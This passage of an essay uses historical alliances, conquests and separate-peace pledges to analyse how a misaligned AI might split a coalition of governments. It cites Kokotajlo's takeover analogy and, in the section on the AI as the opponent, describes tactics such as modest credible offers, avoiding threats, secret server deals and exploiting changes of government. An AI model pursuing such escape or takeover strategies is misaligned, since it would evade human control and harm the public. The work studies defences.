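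Around 1780, the Marathas (a confederacy of states in western and central India), Hyderabad and Mysore formed a coalition to drive out the East India Company. The Company broke it up with separate deals. It returned a disputed district to Hyderabad, paid one Maratha ruler to stay out of the fighting, and used another to negotiate peace with the other Marathas in 1782, which left Mysore to fight on alone.

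The next year a French commander, Bussy, wondered whether the three could unite again. Rajmohan Gandhi writes in *Modern South India* that the Indian powers were not interested in allying with one another. By October 1787 the British governor-general, Cornwallis, was trying to bring the Marathas and Hyderabad into a coalition against Mysore's ruler, Tipu Sultan, as *History of Tipu Sultan* records. Both joined, and in 1792 they and the British divided half of Tipu's territory.

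Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior?*, examined the negotiations before that war and concluded that the Company's allies were acting strategically, though historians have usually blamed such choices on short-sightedness. In 1784 the British Parliament limited the Company's freedom to start wars in India, which made its promises more believable.

Oak and Swamy (2009), in *Commitment and Conquest*, argue that the Company's military strength alone might have united Indian states against it, but the states did not unite because they trusted the Company's promises more than one another's. The 2010 version is more cautious. It accepts that military strength and mutual distrust also mattered, and calls the Company's credibility imperfect but essential. Roy (2013), in *Rethinking the origins of British India*, also attributes the Company's success partly to its rivals' strategies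 and its taxable resources.

A law or technical safeguard that made an AI's promises more believable could prevent a war, as Goldstein and Mohseni hope. But unless it also protected outsiders, it could help the AI recruit partners against everyone else.

The 1784 law did not restrain the Company for long. In 1798 a new governor-general, Richard Wellesley, began to expand a system of *subsidiary alliances*. Under a typical treaty, the Company stationed troops in a ruler's territory and promised to defend him. The ruler paid for the troops but did not command them. He had to dismiss officers from other European countries and could deal with foreign powers only through the Company. If he fell behind on his payments, the Company took land instead, which left him with less revenue and a greater need for protection.

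Hyderabad signed first, in 1798. Its ruler, the Nizam, knew that the Company was unreliable, because it had stood aside three years earlier while the Marathas defeated him. He agreed to pay about 2.4 million rupees a year for some 6,000 men. In 1800 he accepted a larger force and paid for it with the land he had won from Mysore as the Company's partner. In 1853 a later Nizam gave up the revenues of another province, Berar, to pay for a further British-led force. Hyderabad could survive each demand, as in Fearon's model of gradual concessions. The Company did keep its central promise of protection, and the Marathas never invaded Hyderabad again. The state survived until India annexed it in 1948, a year after British rule ended.

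Awadh, in northern India, fared worse. It began paying for Company troops in the 1760s and 1770s. In 1801 Wellesley made its ruler sign a treaty that took about half of his territory, guaranteed him the rest and obliged him to govern well. Although Awadh had been its ally for ninety years, the Company annexed what remained in 1856 on the ground that it was badly governed.

The Marathas held out until they began fighting each other. In 1802 one of their leaders, Holkar, drove out the Peshwa, the confederacy's nominal head, who then signed a subsidiary treaty with the Company to get his capital back. Two other Maratha rulers, Scindia and Bhonsle, went to war over the treaty in 1803. Holkar stayed out until they had lost, and then fought the Company alone. The Peshwa came to resent his dependence and rebelled in 1817. The Company abolished his office and sent him away with a pension.

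British behaviour changed after the uprising of 1857, in which Awadh was a centre of resistance while Hyderabad and many other princely states stayed loyal. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the treaties with Indian princes and to seek no more territory. The princes had just shown how useful they were, and the British mostly kept this promise until they left in 1947.

### Conquerors as precedents for an AI

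Kokotajlo uses Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque to argue that an AI could take over much of the world without overwhelming power. Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from 1506, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. All three began with a tiny share of their region's resources, had better but not vastly better technology, and had to learn local politics as they went.

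Kokotajlo attributes their success to technology combined with diplomatic and strategic skill, which he thinks came from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports along the African coast. The Incas had never met such people. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's intelligence might make up for its lack of experience. He pictures a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge.

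The conquerors won even though they were divided. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, then recruited the survivors. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler managed to play the Spaniards against one another, and admits that skill is only part of the answer. He expects that AIs could likewise win while competing with one another, which is a reason to doubt that their rivalry would protect people.

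The strongest objection concerns disease. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan before the final siege and killed the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out. An epidemic probably killed Atahualpa's father too, which led to a civil war over the succession. After Matthew Barnett and others raised this point, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew the limit after reading three histories, and he points out that neither plague nor civil war helped Albuquerque. Disease and diplomacy are also hard to separate, since the epidemic in Peru helped create the division that Pizarro exploited.

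Kokotajlo also considers whether he has picked only conquerors who succeeded. He replies that three such conquerors from one small region within a few years can hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had few failed attempts. That second claim is too strong. In 1517, two years before Cortés, Maya warriors killed about half of a Spanish expedition to Yucatán. An army of several hundred that landed in Florida in 1528 had four known survivors. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513 and did not secure Hormuz until 1515.

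The failures suggest that small Spanish forces won quickly where one power dominated many resentful subjects and where capturing a single ruler or city could bring down its rule. They did badly where they found no such power to turn people against. Luck also mattered, since Cortés would probably have lost if Tlaxcala had accepted the Aztec offer. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that these examples prove nothing about AI. The cases are evidence that a weak newcomer can divide much larger powers, but weaker evidence of how often it would succeed.

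### How the early partners fared

The fairest comparison is between partners and nearby powers that resisted:

| Partner | What became of it | Resister | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala | Kept limited self-government for three centuries | Tenochtitlan | Cortés and his allies destroyed it in 1521 |
| Paullu Inca | Kept his title and estates until his death | Manco Inca's heirs | The Spaniards executed the last of them in 1572 |
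| Hyderabad | Lost land and control of its foreign policy, but survived until 1948 | Tipu Sultan's Mysore | Lost half its land in 1792; Tipu died fighting in 1799 |
| Awadh | Lost half its land in 1801 and the rest in 1856 | Scindia's Gwalior | Lost land in 1803, but survived until 1947 |
| The Peshwa | Regained his throne in 1803 and lost it in 1818 | Holkar's Indore | Lost land, but survived until 1947 |

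Partners did better than resisters in three of these five pairs. The pairs are not a random sample, and some of the resisters lasted only because they eventually made terms with the British too. Still, signing early seems to have improved a ruler's prospects for about a generation, and less reliably after that. Leaders such as Paullu often gained more than their people did.

No partner in the table kept its independence. Hyderabad and the Marathas would probably have done better if nobody had signed with the Company. Tlaxcala is a harder case because a united front against Cortés would have left it under an Aztec blockade. In that respect it resembles the small state facing destruction.

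Later partners learned less from earlier betrayals than one might expect. The Incas had no news of what had happened in Mexico. Indian rulers knew the Company's record, and the Maratha minister Nana Fadnavis kept its troops out of the capital for as long as he lived. Two years after his death, the Peshwa signed a treaty with the Company because he feared Holkar's army more. Rulers who had a more immediate enemy and nobody else to turn to accepted a protector even when they knew it might betray them.

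Governments today would know these histories, and news of a betrayal could reach all of them within hours. An AI that still needed more signers would therefore have a reason to treat its first ones well. It would lose that reason once it had enough signers, so a good record up to then would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterward.

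## Do pledges against a separate peace hold?

Coalition members might promise one another to refuse whatever an AI offered. Similarly, wartime allies have often promised not to make a *separate peace*, in which one ally settles with the enemy while the others are still at war. In 1463 the Pope, Burgundy and Venice agreed to go on crusade against the Ottoman Sultan and to make peace with him only if all three consented. The crusade never set out, and Venice made its own peace in 1479.

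An ally that breaks a pledge against a separate peace has no deposit to lose, so it mainly risks its reputation. Suppose victory is worth 10 to an ally, defeat is worth nothing, and fighting on brings losses of 2 either way. The enemy offers a peace worth 5 if the enemy keeps it and nothing if the enemy breaks it. An ally that sees a 60 per cent chance of victory expects 4 from fighting on. If it sees a 90 per cent chance that the enemy will keep the peace, it expects 4.5 from accepting, so it leaves the war. If breaking its pledge would also do damage of 1 to its reputation, leaving is worth only 3.5, so it stays.

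If the chance of victory is only 30 per cent, fighting on is worth 1, and the same pledge makes no difference. One departure can also lead to others. If an ally's exit cuts the remaining members' chance of victory from 60 to 40 per cent, fighting on is worth 2 to each of them, and the pledge is no longer strong enough to keep them fighting.

### Prussia in 1795

In 1793 Britain signed agreements with Russia, Sardinia, Spain, Naples, Prussia and Portugal about the war against revolutionary France. Each included some version of a promise not to make a separate peace (Jarrett 2017, *Collective Security and Coalition*).

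Ten weeks after signing, Frederick William II of Prussia told Britain he was reluctant to fight for another year. He wanted a subsidy and a guarantee of the land he had just taken from Poland. A British envoy, Lord Malmesbury, looked into the king's finances and found that he had spent 71 million of the 87 million crowns he inherited. Malmesbury wrote that the king was not worth a guinea if Britain could do without him, but he feared that if Britain needed him, no sum would be too much to pay.

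Britain paid for Prussian troops in 1794, but the agreement left it unclear who commanded them, and the foreign secretary, Lord Grenville, considered the subsidy a failure. Prussia began peace talks with France at Basel that winter. In January 1795 its allies Austria and Russia secretly agreed how to divide what remained of Poland, and promised to defend their shares against Prussia if necessary. Prussia's king, Frederick William, suspected this and wanted his army free.

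The British prime minister, William Pitt, proposed to try again by offering Prussia £1.6 million a year for 60,000 men, plus up to £2 million in bonuses for recovering Dutch territory. Grenville replied that no sum would make Prussia fight hard in a war that would bring it nothing except its expenses. The cabinet approved the plan, dropped it and approved it again. It sent the offer from London on 10 April, five days after Prussia had made peace.

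France kept occupying Prussia's lands west of the Rhine and left any compensation to a later settlement. In return, Prussia got peace and a neutral zone across northern Germany under its protection. Spain made peace in July and Hesse-Kassel in August. Even Hanover, which belonged to Britain's King George III, later joined the neutral zone.

Austria gained little on the Rhine by staying in the war. According to the Deutsches Historisches Museum's *The Peace of Basel, 1795*, Austria had to give up territory west of the Upper Rhine in 1797. Prussia kept to its peace until 1806, when, as Emerson Kent's *Treaty of Basel 1795* notes, it joined a new coalition against France. Napoleon defeated Prussia within weeks and took about half its territory the following year. The separate peace had served Prussia well for eleven years, but it had also helped France defeat its other opponents.

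Jarrett argues that the coalition failed largely because the allies had no general agreement on what they were fighting for. The Dutch leader Laurens van de Spiegel had warned in 1793 that agreements between pairs of states would not be enough.

The allies who later fought Napoleon drew up a more uniform agreement at Chaumont in March 1814. Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, reproduces the text in *HC Deb 02 May 1814 vol 27 cc622-31*. Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to negotiate separately. Britain would divide £5 million equally among the other three in monthly instalments, so an ally that left early could expect to lose the remaining payments. The pledge held, but it was much easier to keep than the promises of 1793, because the allies were already inside France when they made it and Napoleon abdicated a few weeks later.

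### Russia in 1918

In September 1914 Britain, France and Russia promised "not to conclude peace separately during the present war." They also agreed that none would propose peace terms without the others' consent. Japan and Italy joined the pledge in 1915.

Germany soon tested the pledge. In 1915 it approached Tsar Nicholas II through a Danish businessman, but the Tsar refused to negotiate. Britain and France had by then promised him Constantinople if they won, so he had more to gain from victory than Prussia had in 1795.

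By early 1917 Russia had lost well over a million soldiers, and its cities were short of food. A revolution removed the Tsar in March, but the new government kept his promise and launched another offensive that summer. The attack failed, and the army began to fall apart. Germany had helped the Bolshevik leader Vladimir Lenin, who opposed the war, travel home from Switzerland. His party seized power in November and felt no obligation to keep the Tsar's promise.

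The Bolsheviks invited all the warring countries to make peace, but Russia's allies did not accept. Russia then agreed to a ceasefire and began talks with Germany at Brest-Litovsk. When Russia's negotiators walked out in February 1918, the German army advanced almost unopposed. Germany demanded more, and Russia signed the peace treaty on 3 March.

Under the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, Russia gave up control of Finland, Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic provinces, and surrendered territory in the Caucasus to the Ottoman Empire. It lost about a third of its population and most of its coal mines, and had to demobilise its army. Lenin accepted these terms because he could not keep fighting and expected revolution to spread to Germany. He didn't need to trust Germany, because he preferred even a bad treaty to losing his government.

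The peace hurt Russia's former allies as well. Germany moved dozens of divisions west and launched a huge attack in France later that month. Romania, which could not hold out without Russian support, made its own peace in May. The Allies still won the war in November, and the Soviet government cancelled the treaty two days after the armistice. Russia escaped some of the consequences of its separate peace because the allies it had abandoned kept fighting.

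### France in 1940

On 28 March 1940, Britain and France promised not to negotiate or conclude an armistice or peace treaty except by mutual agreement. Paul Reynaud, who had become French prime minister a week earlier, wanted to fight the war more vigorously. Germany invaded on 10 May and entered Paris on 14 June.

The pledge delayed France's exit from the war by a few days. Reynaud asked Britain to release France from the pledge, and on 16 June the British cabinet agreed that France could ask for terms if it first sent its fleet to British ports. Later that day Britain offered instead to unite the two countries under one government. The French cabinet did not accept, Reynaud resigned, and his successor, Marshal Philippe Pétain, asked Germany for an armistice, which a French general signed on 22 June.

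France could have fought on. It still had a powerful navy and an empire in Africa, and some ministers wanted to move the government there. The Norwegian and Dutch governments had gone to London and continued the war with whatever ships and colonies they still had. But many French leaders expected Britain to lose soon too, in which case fighting on would only have delayed a worse settlement.

Hitler made the offer more attractive by asking for less than he might have. He wanted to keep the French fleet and colonies out of British hands, so he left both under a French government. The fleet had to disarm, German troops occupied about three-fifths of the country, and France paid heavy occupation costs. Germany also kept more than a million French prisoners.

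Britain didn't trust Hitler to leave the French fleet alone. On 3 July 1940 it attacked its former ally's ships in Algeria and killed almost 1,300 sailors. In November 1942 Germany occupied the rest of France, and French crews sank much of the remaining fleet to keep it from the Germans.

### The alliance that held

On 1 January 1942, 26 governments signed the Declaration by United Nations. Each promised to use its full resources against the Axis countries it was at war with, and not to make a separate armistice or peace. Britain and the Soviet Union had made each other a similar promise in July 1941, three weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

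In January 1943 President Roosevelt announced that the Allies would demand unconditional surrender. One purpose was to reassure Stalin that Britain and the United States would not settle with Germany while the Soviet Union did most of the fighting on land. The demand also gave the Allies a clear way to judge each other's loyalty, because any private discussion of terms would now contradict a public policy. Critics have argued ever since that the demand prolonged the war by giving Germans less reason to overthrow Hitler or stop fighting.

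Some episodes during the alliance raised suspicion that the Soviet Union might make a separate peace with Germany. A Soviet intelligence officer, Pavel Sudoplatov, later said he had sounded out the Bulgarian ambassador in July 1941 about what Germany would want in return for peace. He described the approach as a deception to gain time. In 1943 a German official, Peter Kleist, met an intermediary in Stockholm who claimed to have Soviet contacts. Historians disagree about whether Stalin wanted a deal or was using the rumours to press his allies to invade France. A member that seems tempted to make a separate peace can get more help from the others, as Prussia had tried to do. In any case, Hitler refused to negotiate seriously.

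Germany made its clearest offer to the western Allies in April 1945, when Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, proposed to surrender to them and keep fighting the Soviet Union. Churchill and President Truman refused and told Stalin. By then Germany had almost nothing left to offer, so they gave up very little by refusing.

The Axis powers made a similar pledge, but Italy broke it. In December 1941, Germany, Italy and Japan promised not to make a separate peace with Britain or the United States. Italy changed governments in July 1943, after the Allies had landed in Sicily, and signed an armistice with them in September. Germany occupied most of the country and sent hundreds of thousands of Italian soldiers to labour camps.

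Finland got out of such a pledge by changing presidents. In June 1944 its president, Risto Ryti, needed German weapons to stop a Soviet offensive, and Germany demanded a promise not to make a separate peace. Ryti made the promise in a personal letter. Once the front was stable he resigned, and his successor told Germany that the promise did not bind him. Finland made peace in September. It lost land and paid reparations but kept its independence.

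### Rewards, threats and the choice of target

In political science, a *wedge strategy* is an attempt to split an opposing alliance or stop one from forming. The state that tries it is the divider, and the state it tries to win over is the target. *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (Crawford 2011) argues that the strategies likely to have significant effects rely on selective accommodation, giving concessions to some opponents and not others. In 1939 Hitler offered Stalin territory in eastern Europe, and their pact left Germany free to fight in the west. Britain made concessions to Italy in the late 1930s, but Italy still entered the war on Germany's side.

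Britain had more success with Spain. In 1940 it worked with the United States to offer Spain economic help in exchange for staying out of the war. Crawford's *Wedge Strategy, Balancing, and the Deviant Case of Spain, 1940–41* (2008) concludes that Spain would have entered the war without the British strategy.

Wallsh, Taffer and Gorenburg (2022), in *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies*, write that Crawford expects rewards to work best when the divider asks for something modest, such as neutrality, and encourages the target to keep doing what it is already doing. Spain was not yet fighting, so Britain only needed it to stay out of the war. France likewise wanted Prussia to stop fighting, and Prussia was already doing as little as it could.

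The offer must also be believable. *The Power to Divide* (Crawford 2022) examines eight cases from around the two world wars and finds that dividers do best with credible concessions. Crawford adds that a divider's own allies can get in the way, for instance by objecting to what it wants to give up. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee 2022) reports that Crawford also asks whether the divider can outbid its rival on the issues the target cares about most, and whether it can deliver the reward without anyone else's consent and soon enough to matter. In 1943 Hitler could have offered to return Soviet land, but the offer would have been hard to believe because he had broken his last pact with Stalin within two years.

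Yasuhiro Izumikawa disputes Crawford's view that rewards work better than coercion, and considers the two equally viable. His theory, which the Rising Powers Initiative summarises, depends on *reward power*, a divider's ability to give the target what it wants. He argues that dividers usually prefer rewards, but turn to coercion when the target's close alignment with their main enemy poses a grave threat and they lack the reward power to draw the target away.

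Izumikawa's main cases concern American policy towards the alliance between China and the Soviet Union. In 1953 the United States continued its embargo on China, so China asked for more Soviet help when the Soviet Union was struggling to meet demands at home. He argues that the resulting friction contributed to the later split. Coercion can thus divide allies by making one need more help than the other can easily give.

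Wallsh and colleagues compared nine attempts to divide allies, six of them by China or Russia since 2013. Of the five attempts that included rewards, two succeeded, two had mixed results and one failed. The other four relied entirely on threats, punishment or interference in the target's politics. All four failed, and three strengthened the target's alliance.

Germany's attempt to divide France and Britain in 1905 began well but failed. Germany challenged France's position in Morocco to show that Britain would not help. France dismissed its foreign minister and offered direct talks, but Germany insisted on an international conference. That alarmed Britain, which supported France, and the two countries became closer than before.

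The two successes were Russia's sale of weapons to Turkey, which divided Turkey from its NATO allies, and American policy towards Egypt in the 1970s. The United States refused to help Egypt while Egypt depended on Soviet troops. After the 1973 war, the United States helped Egypt recover the Sinai Peninsula from Israel and gave it economic aid, which the Soviet Union could not match. Egypt left the Soviet camp and made peace with Israel in 1979, despite an Arab commitment not to make a separate peace. The Arab League suspended Egypt for ten years, but Egypt got Sinai back.

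Nine cases cannot settle the dispute between Crawford and Izumikawa. If dividers use threats mainly when they have nothing attractive to offer, threats will be used in the hardest cases and will look less effective than they are. The choice of target creates a similar problem. *Major Power Rivalry and Wedge Strategy of Concessions* (2024) finds, in data from 1960 to 2010, that major powers give more aid to a rival's ally when that ally and its protector are drifting apart. So an alliance that breaks after such an offer may have been close to breaking anyway.

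### Why some allies stay

Hope of victory, help from allies, fear of the enemy and the lack of a believable offer could each explain why an alliance holds. In the main cases these conditions looked roughly like this:

| Ally | Hope of victory | Help from allies | Enemy's offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prussia, 1795 | Low, with little to gain | A subsidy, renewed too late | Neutrality on believable terms | Left |
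| Russia, 1918 | Almost none | None the new government could rely on | Harsh, but better than invasion | Left |
| France, 1940 | Almost none | Limited troops and aircraft | A government, a fleet and colonies | Left |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | High | Large and growing | None it could trust | Stayed |

In most rows, the conditions all favor the same outcome, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The Soviet Union in late 1941 helps separate them. The German army was close to Moscow and little American aid had arrived, yet the Soviet Union kept fighting. Hitler wanted to destroy the Soviet state and seize its land, so there was no tolerable peace to accept. Fear of the enemy and the lack of an offer seem to have been enough while the army could still resist. Russia in 1918 also had good reason to fear Germany, but its army could no longer resist.

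Aid probably did more to help the Soviet Union fight than to keep it from making a separate peace. The United States sent it about $11 billion worth of supplies, including hundreds of thousands of trucks, mostly after the crisis of 1941. Grenville's objection to the Prussian subsidy fits this pattern, since money helped allies that already had their own reasons to fight but could not give Prussia a reason to do so.

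Expected defeat comes closest to explaining which states made a separate peace. Russia, France, Italy and Finland all did so when they thought they could not win, Italy despite having good reason to fear German revenge. Prussia is the exception. Its army was still intact, but it left the war because it cared more about its share of Poland than about defeating France.

Pledges against a separate peace are weak evidence that pledging keeps governments in a war, because governments tend to sign when they already mean to fight on. Of the 26 governments that signed the Declaration by United Nations in January 1942, eight were in exile from occupied countries and nine were in Central America or the Caribbean, far from any German or Japanese army. Most of these governments had little to offer in a separate deal or little reason to seek one. The Soviet Union was fighting for its existence when it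 signed, and would probably have stayed in the war without the declaration.

The promise still had some value, since France and the first revolutionary government in Russia both treated theirs as a real obligation, at least for a while. But a promise like this binds a government only while it stays in power. In Russia, France, Italy and Finland, new leaders made the separate peace after those who favoured fighting on had lost power or resigned.

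### When the other side is an AI

An AI could meet many of Crawford's conditions better than Hitler could in 1943. It might ask a government only to leave certain data centres alone, which is a smaller request than changing sides. It could deliver software or medical research at once and without anyone's permission, and it could offer each government whatever that government wanted most. It would have no allies to object, unless it depended on other AIs or on parties that had already signed deals with it.

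The Allies of 1942 also had an enemy that had already attacked many of them. An AI trying to divide a coalition would do better to attack nobody, since threats often drive allies together. Governments would then have to make their promises while the danger still seemed hypothetical. Some would sign because the pledge required nothing of them yet, and nobody would know which ones until the AI made its first offer.

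Breaches would also be harder to detect. Russia's allies could plainly see that its army had stopped fighting, but a state could secretly rent servers to an AI. Secrecy weakens a pledge as it weakens a bond. If the ally that stayed in the war to protect its reputation had only an even chance of being caught leaving, it would find leaving exactly as attractive as staying.

A deal with an AI could also do more harm than an ordinary separate peace, because a state that gives the AI chips and electricity makes it stronger. When Prussia left the war, France had one fewer army to fight but gained no Prussian troops. The 1939 pact between Germany and the Soviet Union is a closer comparison, because the Soviet Union sent Germany oil and grain until the night Germany invaded.

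Time might also favour the AI. From 1942 the Allies could expect American factories to widen their advantage, so they had reason to wait. If a coalition faced an AI that was improving quickly, its chances of winning would shrink, and its members would find their pledge against a separate peace harder to keep each year.

A coalition is safer if the AI needs every member's consent to get what it wants. But if the coalition needs every member's consent to act against the AI, a single member can block action. Lee reports that Crawford sees this weakness in NATO, where a rival can gain a great deal by winning over one ally, even a very weak one. A coalition could let a majority decide to cut off an escaped AI while still requiring unanimity for any agreement with it.

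An AI could also wait for a change of government, or try to bring one about, as Germany did when it helped Lenin return to Russia. A pledge would be more likely to survive a change of leader if it were written into national law and other members could check that data centres were complying.

Members might demand the equivalent of unconditional surrender by promising to accept nothing from an escaped AI except its shutdown. That would make private bargaining an obvious breach. It would also rule out rewarding the AI for revealing what it had done, and might leave it with no reason to stop fighting. A narrower rule would let governments hear an AI's offers but require them to report each one to the other members, as Churchill and Truman did with Himmler's.

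## What happened when firms were offered separate deals

When a competitor gets into trouble, a company can take its customers. This gives companies an incentive to make separate deals that wartime allies usually don't have. The incentive affected how oil companies responded to Libya between 1970 and 1973, and how American law firms responded to President Trump in 2025. In each case the stronger party was a government with legal power over the firms, and it relied mostly on threats. A misaligned AI would lack that legal power, but it could offer rewards as well as make threats.

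### Libya and Occidental, 1970

Colonel Muammar Qaddafi took power in Libya in September 1969 and soon asked foreign oil companies for higher payments. Libya based the companies' tax on each barrel on an official *posted price*, which was then $2.23.

Seven large companies, known as the majors, had oil in both Libya and the Persian Gulf, so they could still supply their customers if Libya cut their production. Smaller independent companies often couldn't. One independent, Occidental Petroleum, produced 660,000 barrels a day in Libya in 1970, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Occidental has agreement to resume Libyan operations*. It had almost no other oil for its European customers. The journalist Anthony Sampson writes that Exxon, the largest major, knew that Occidental's chairman, Armand Hammer, was far more vulnerable to pressure.

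Libya pressed Occidental first. From May 1970 it made the company cut production by more than a third. That summer Occidental's chairman, Armand Hammer, asked Exxon to replace the lost oil at close to cost so he could refuse Libya's demands. Exxon offered oil only at the price it charged other outside buyers, which would have made refusing very expensive.

Exxon may have misjudged its own interests by not helping Occidental. Suppose replacing 300,000 barrels a day at cost meant giving up a profit of 40 cents a barrel, or $120,000 a day. If Occidental's surrender led to a tax increase of 15 cents a barrel on the 5 million barrels a day that a major produced worldwide, the major would lose $750,000 a day. Helping Occidental would then be worthwhile if it had more than a 16 per cent chance of preventing the increase. But Exxon would also have been rescuing a competitor whose oil, according to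 Sampson, was flooding Europe and exasperating the majors.

Hammer gave in in early September. Occidental accepted a posted price 30 cents higher, with further small rises over five years, and a tax rate of 58 per cent instead of 50. On a barrel that cost 30 cents to produce, this raised the tax from about 97 cents to $1.29, ignoring royalties.

Three other independents, Continental, Marathon and Amerada Hess, accepted similar terms later in September. Their partner Shell refused, and Libya stopped Shell's share of their joint output. Texaco and Standard Oil of California then accepted, and by early October Exxon, Mobil and BP had too. Governments around the Persian Gulf, where the majors had far more to lose, soon demanded increases of their own.

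### The Libyan Producers' Agreement

In January 1971 Libya made new demands. It again began with the independents, according to *Hunt v. Mobil Oil Corp* (1977), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Occidental and a company owned by the Texan oilman Nelson Bunker Hunt had to accept the demands before 16 January.

This time the majors met secretly in New York to organise joint resistance, and they asked the US Justice Department whether it would treat this as a breach of competition law. The department replied that it had no present intention of suing, provided they let the independents join. On 15 January the companies signed the Libyan Producers' Agreement, in which they promised to compensate any member whose production Libya cut.

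The companies would first share the cut in proportion to their Libyan output. Suppose three companies produce 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000 barrels a day, and Libya halves the first company's output. Their total falls by a quarter, from 1,000,000 to 750,000, so each ends up with three quarters of its usual supply:

| Company | Usual output | After Libya's cut | After sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 250,000 | 375,000 |
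| B | 300,000 | 300,000 | 225,000 |
| C | 200,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 |

If that left a company without enough oil for its existing customers in Europe or the Americas, the producers with Persian Gulf oil would supply the difference at cost. They could instead pay a small sum per barrel, which weakened the promise, because the company needed the oil more than the money. The Gulf oil mattered most if Libya cut everyone's production at once, because sharing would then have achieved nothing.

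The companies also tried to negotiate as a group with all the main oil-exporting countries. The Gulf governments insisted on separate talks, and the United States accepted this. The companies settled with the Gulf governments in February and with Libya in the spring, when they raised Libya's posted price by roughly another 90 cents. The agreement did not prevent this second large increase, though it may have kept one company from giving way before the rest.

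### BP and Hunt lose their field

BP and Hunt each owned half of Libya's Sarir field, which at its height produced 450,000 barrels a day. Although BP had not refused any demand, Libya nationalised its half on 7 December 1971 to punish Britain for failing to stop Iran from seizing three islands in the Persian Gulf.

Libya then told Hunt to sell BP's share of the oil on Libya's behalf. Hunt refused, and later said he had relied on the agreement and on assurances from BP and the other majors. In early 1972 Libya expelled Hunt's staff from the field and halved the amount he could produce. The other companies sent replacement oil to both Hunt and BP.

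The agreement worked for a time. In October 1972 Libya made another demand of Hunt, asking for half of his remaining interest. The Italian state company ENI, which was outside the agreement, had recently accepted a similar arrangement. Hunt refused, and Libya blocked his exports in December. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the agreement describes a meeting in March 1973 at which executives from Continental and Marathon called the agreement a "form of insurance" and credited it with letting Hunt "stand firm". Libya nationalised everything he owned there on 11 June 1973.

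In August 1973 Libya demanded 51 per cent of Occidental's operations, and Occidental accepted. Continental, Marathon and Amerada Hess accepted the same demand within days. On 1 September Libya announced that it was taking 51 per cent of the majors' holdings too.

The agreement could replace Hunt's oil but could not get his field back. The other companies had to give up oil to help him for as long as the dispute lasted. Meanwhile, Libya could run the field itself and sell its oil, so a boycott by the companies in the agreement could not make the field worthless to Libya. An American company, Coastal States, took some of the Sarir oil to refineries in Italy, according to *Hunt v. Coastal States Gas Producing Co*.

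The members also wanted different things. An American diplomat in Tripoli reported a deep rift between the majors and the independents over whether Libya or the Persian Gulf mattered more. Even if Hunt eventually lost, a long fight in Libya could be worthwhile for the majors, though not for Hunt, if it delayed similar demands in the Gulf.

Hunt settled with Libya in 1975 for about $19 million. He also sued the majors for at least $125 million, accusing them of conspiring against him. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of his claim over the nationalisation, because American courts generally refuse to judge a foreign state's official acts in its own territory. Hunt's refusal had left him dependent on his competitors' help, and no court could restore what he had lost.

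### The orders against law firms

Courts helped the American law firms much more. In the spring of 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against five of them: Perkins Coie, Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2026) lists the main penalties, including loss of security clearances, limits on entering federal buildings and cancelled government contracts. The orders also made federal contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. A client could therefore avoid trouble by hiring a different firm.

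Trump called the firms "dishonest and dangerous" and accused them of using the legal system as a weapon against him (The Washington Times, 2026). In court, the administration described them as national security risks with discriminatory hiring practices. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal* quotes the administration's argument that judges cannot tell a president how to handle security clearances.

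Critics saw the orders as revenge. Perkins Coie had worked for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. The Hill noted that Jenner had employed a prosecutor from the investigation into Russian interference in that election, and that Susman had represented the voting-machine company Dominion against Fox News. Objections also came from beyond Trump's political opponents. *WLF Urges D.C. Circuit to Strike Down Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms* (2026), from the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, presents the case that the orders unlawfully singled out firms for their past clients.

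Paul Weiss settled six days after Trump signed the order against it. Eight other firms then made agreements before receiving an order:

| Date in 2025 | Firm | Free legal work promised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | Paul Weiss | $40 million |
| 28 March | Skadden | $100 million |
| 1 April | Willkie Farr | $100 million |
| 2 April | Milbank | $100 million |
| 11 April | Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher, A&O Shearman | $125 million each |
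| 11 April | Cadwalader | $100 million |

The firms promised a total of $940 million for causes that the administration supported. They also agreed to change or drop diversity programmes and to hire lawyers with a range of political views, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*. The first firm to settle promised the least, much as the earliest signers get the best terms in Genicot and Ray's model. But the promises were vague, so the published figures are a poor guide to the real cost.

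The other four firms all sued and won. In the last ruling, on 27 June 2025, Judge Loren AliKhan called the order against Susman "unconstitutional from beginning to end", as Michigan Public's *A fourth judge has blocked a Trump executive order* (2025) reported.

The Justice Department appealed. In March 2026 it announced it was dropping the appeals, then changed its mind in less than a day, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*. The appeals court heard the case on 14 May. According to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al* (2026), a government lawyer argued that judges could not review a president's decision to revoke a security clearance, even if he did it because someone refused to pay a $1 million bribe. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reported that the panel was expected to rule within weeks. One lawyer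 following the case thought the government's best hopes were a dissent from the panel's one Trump-appointed judge and getting the part of the orders about clearances revived.

### Why so many firms settled

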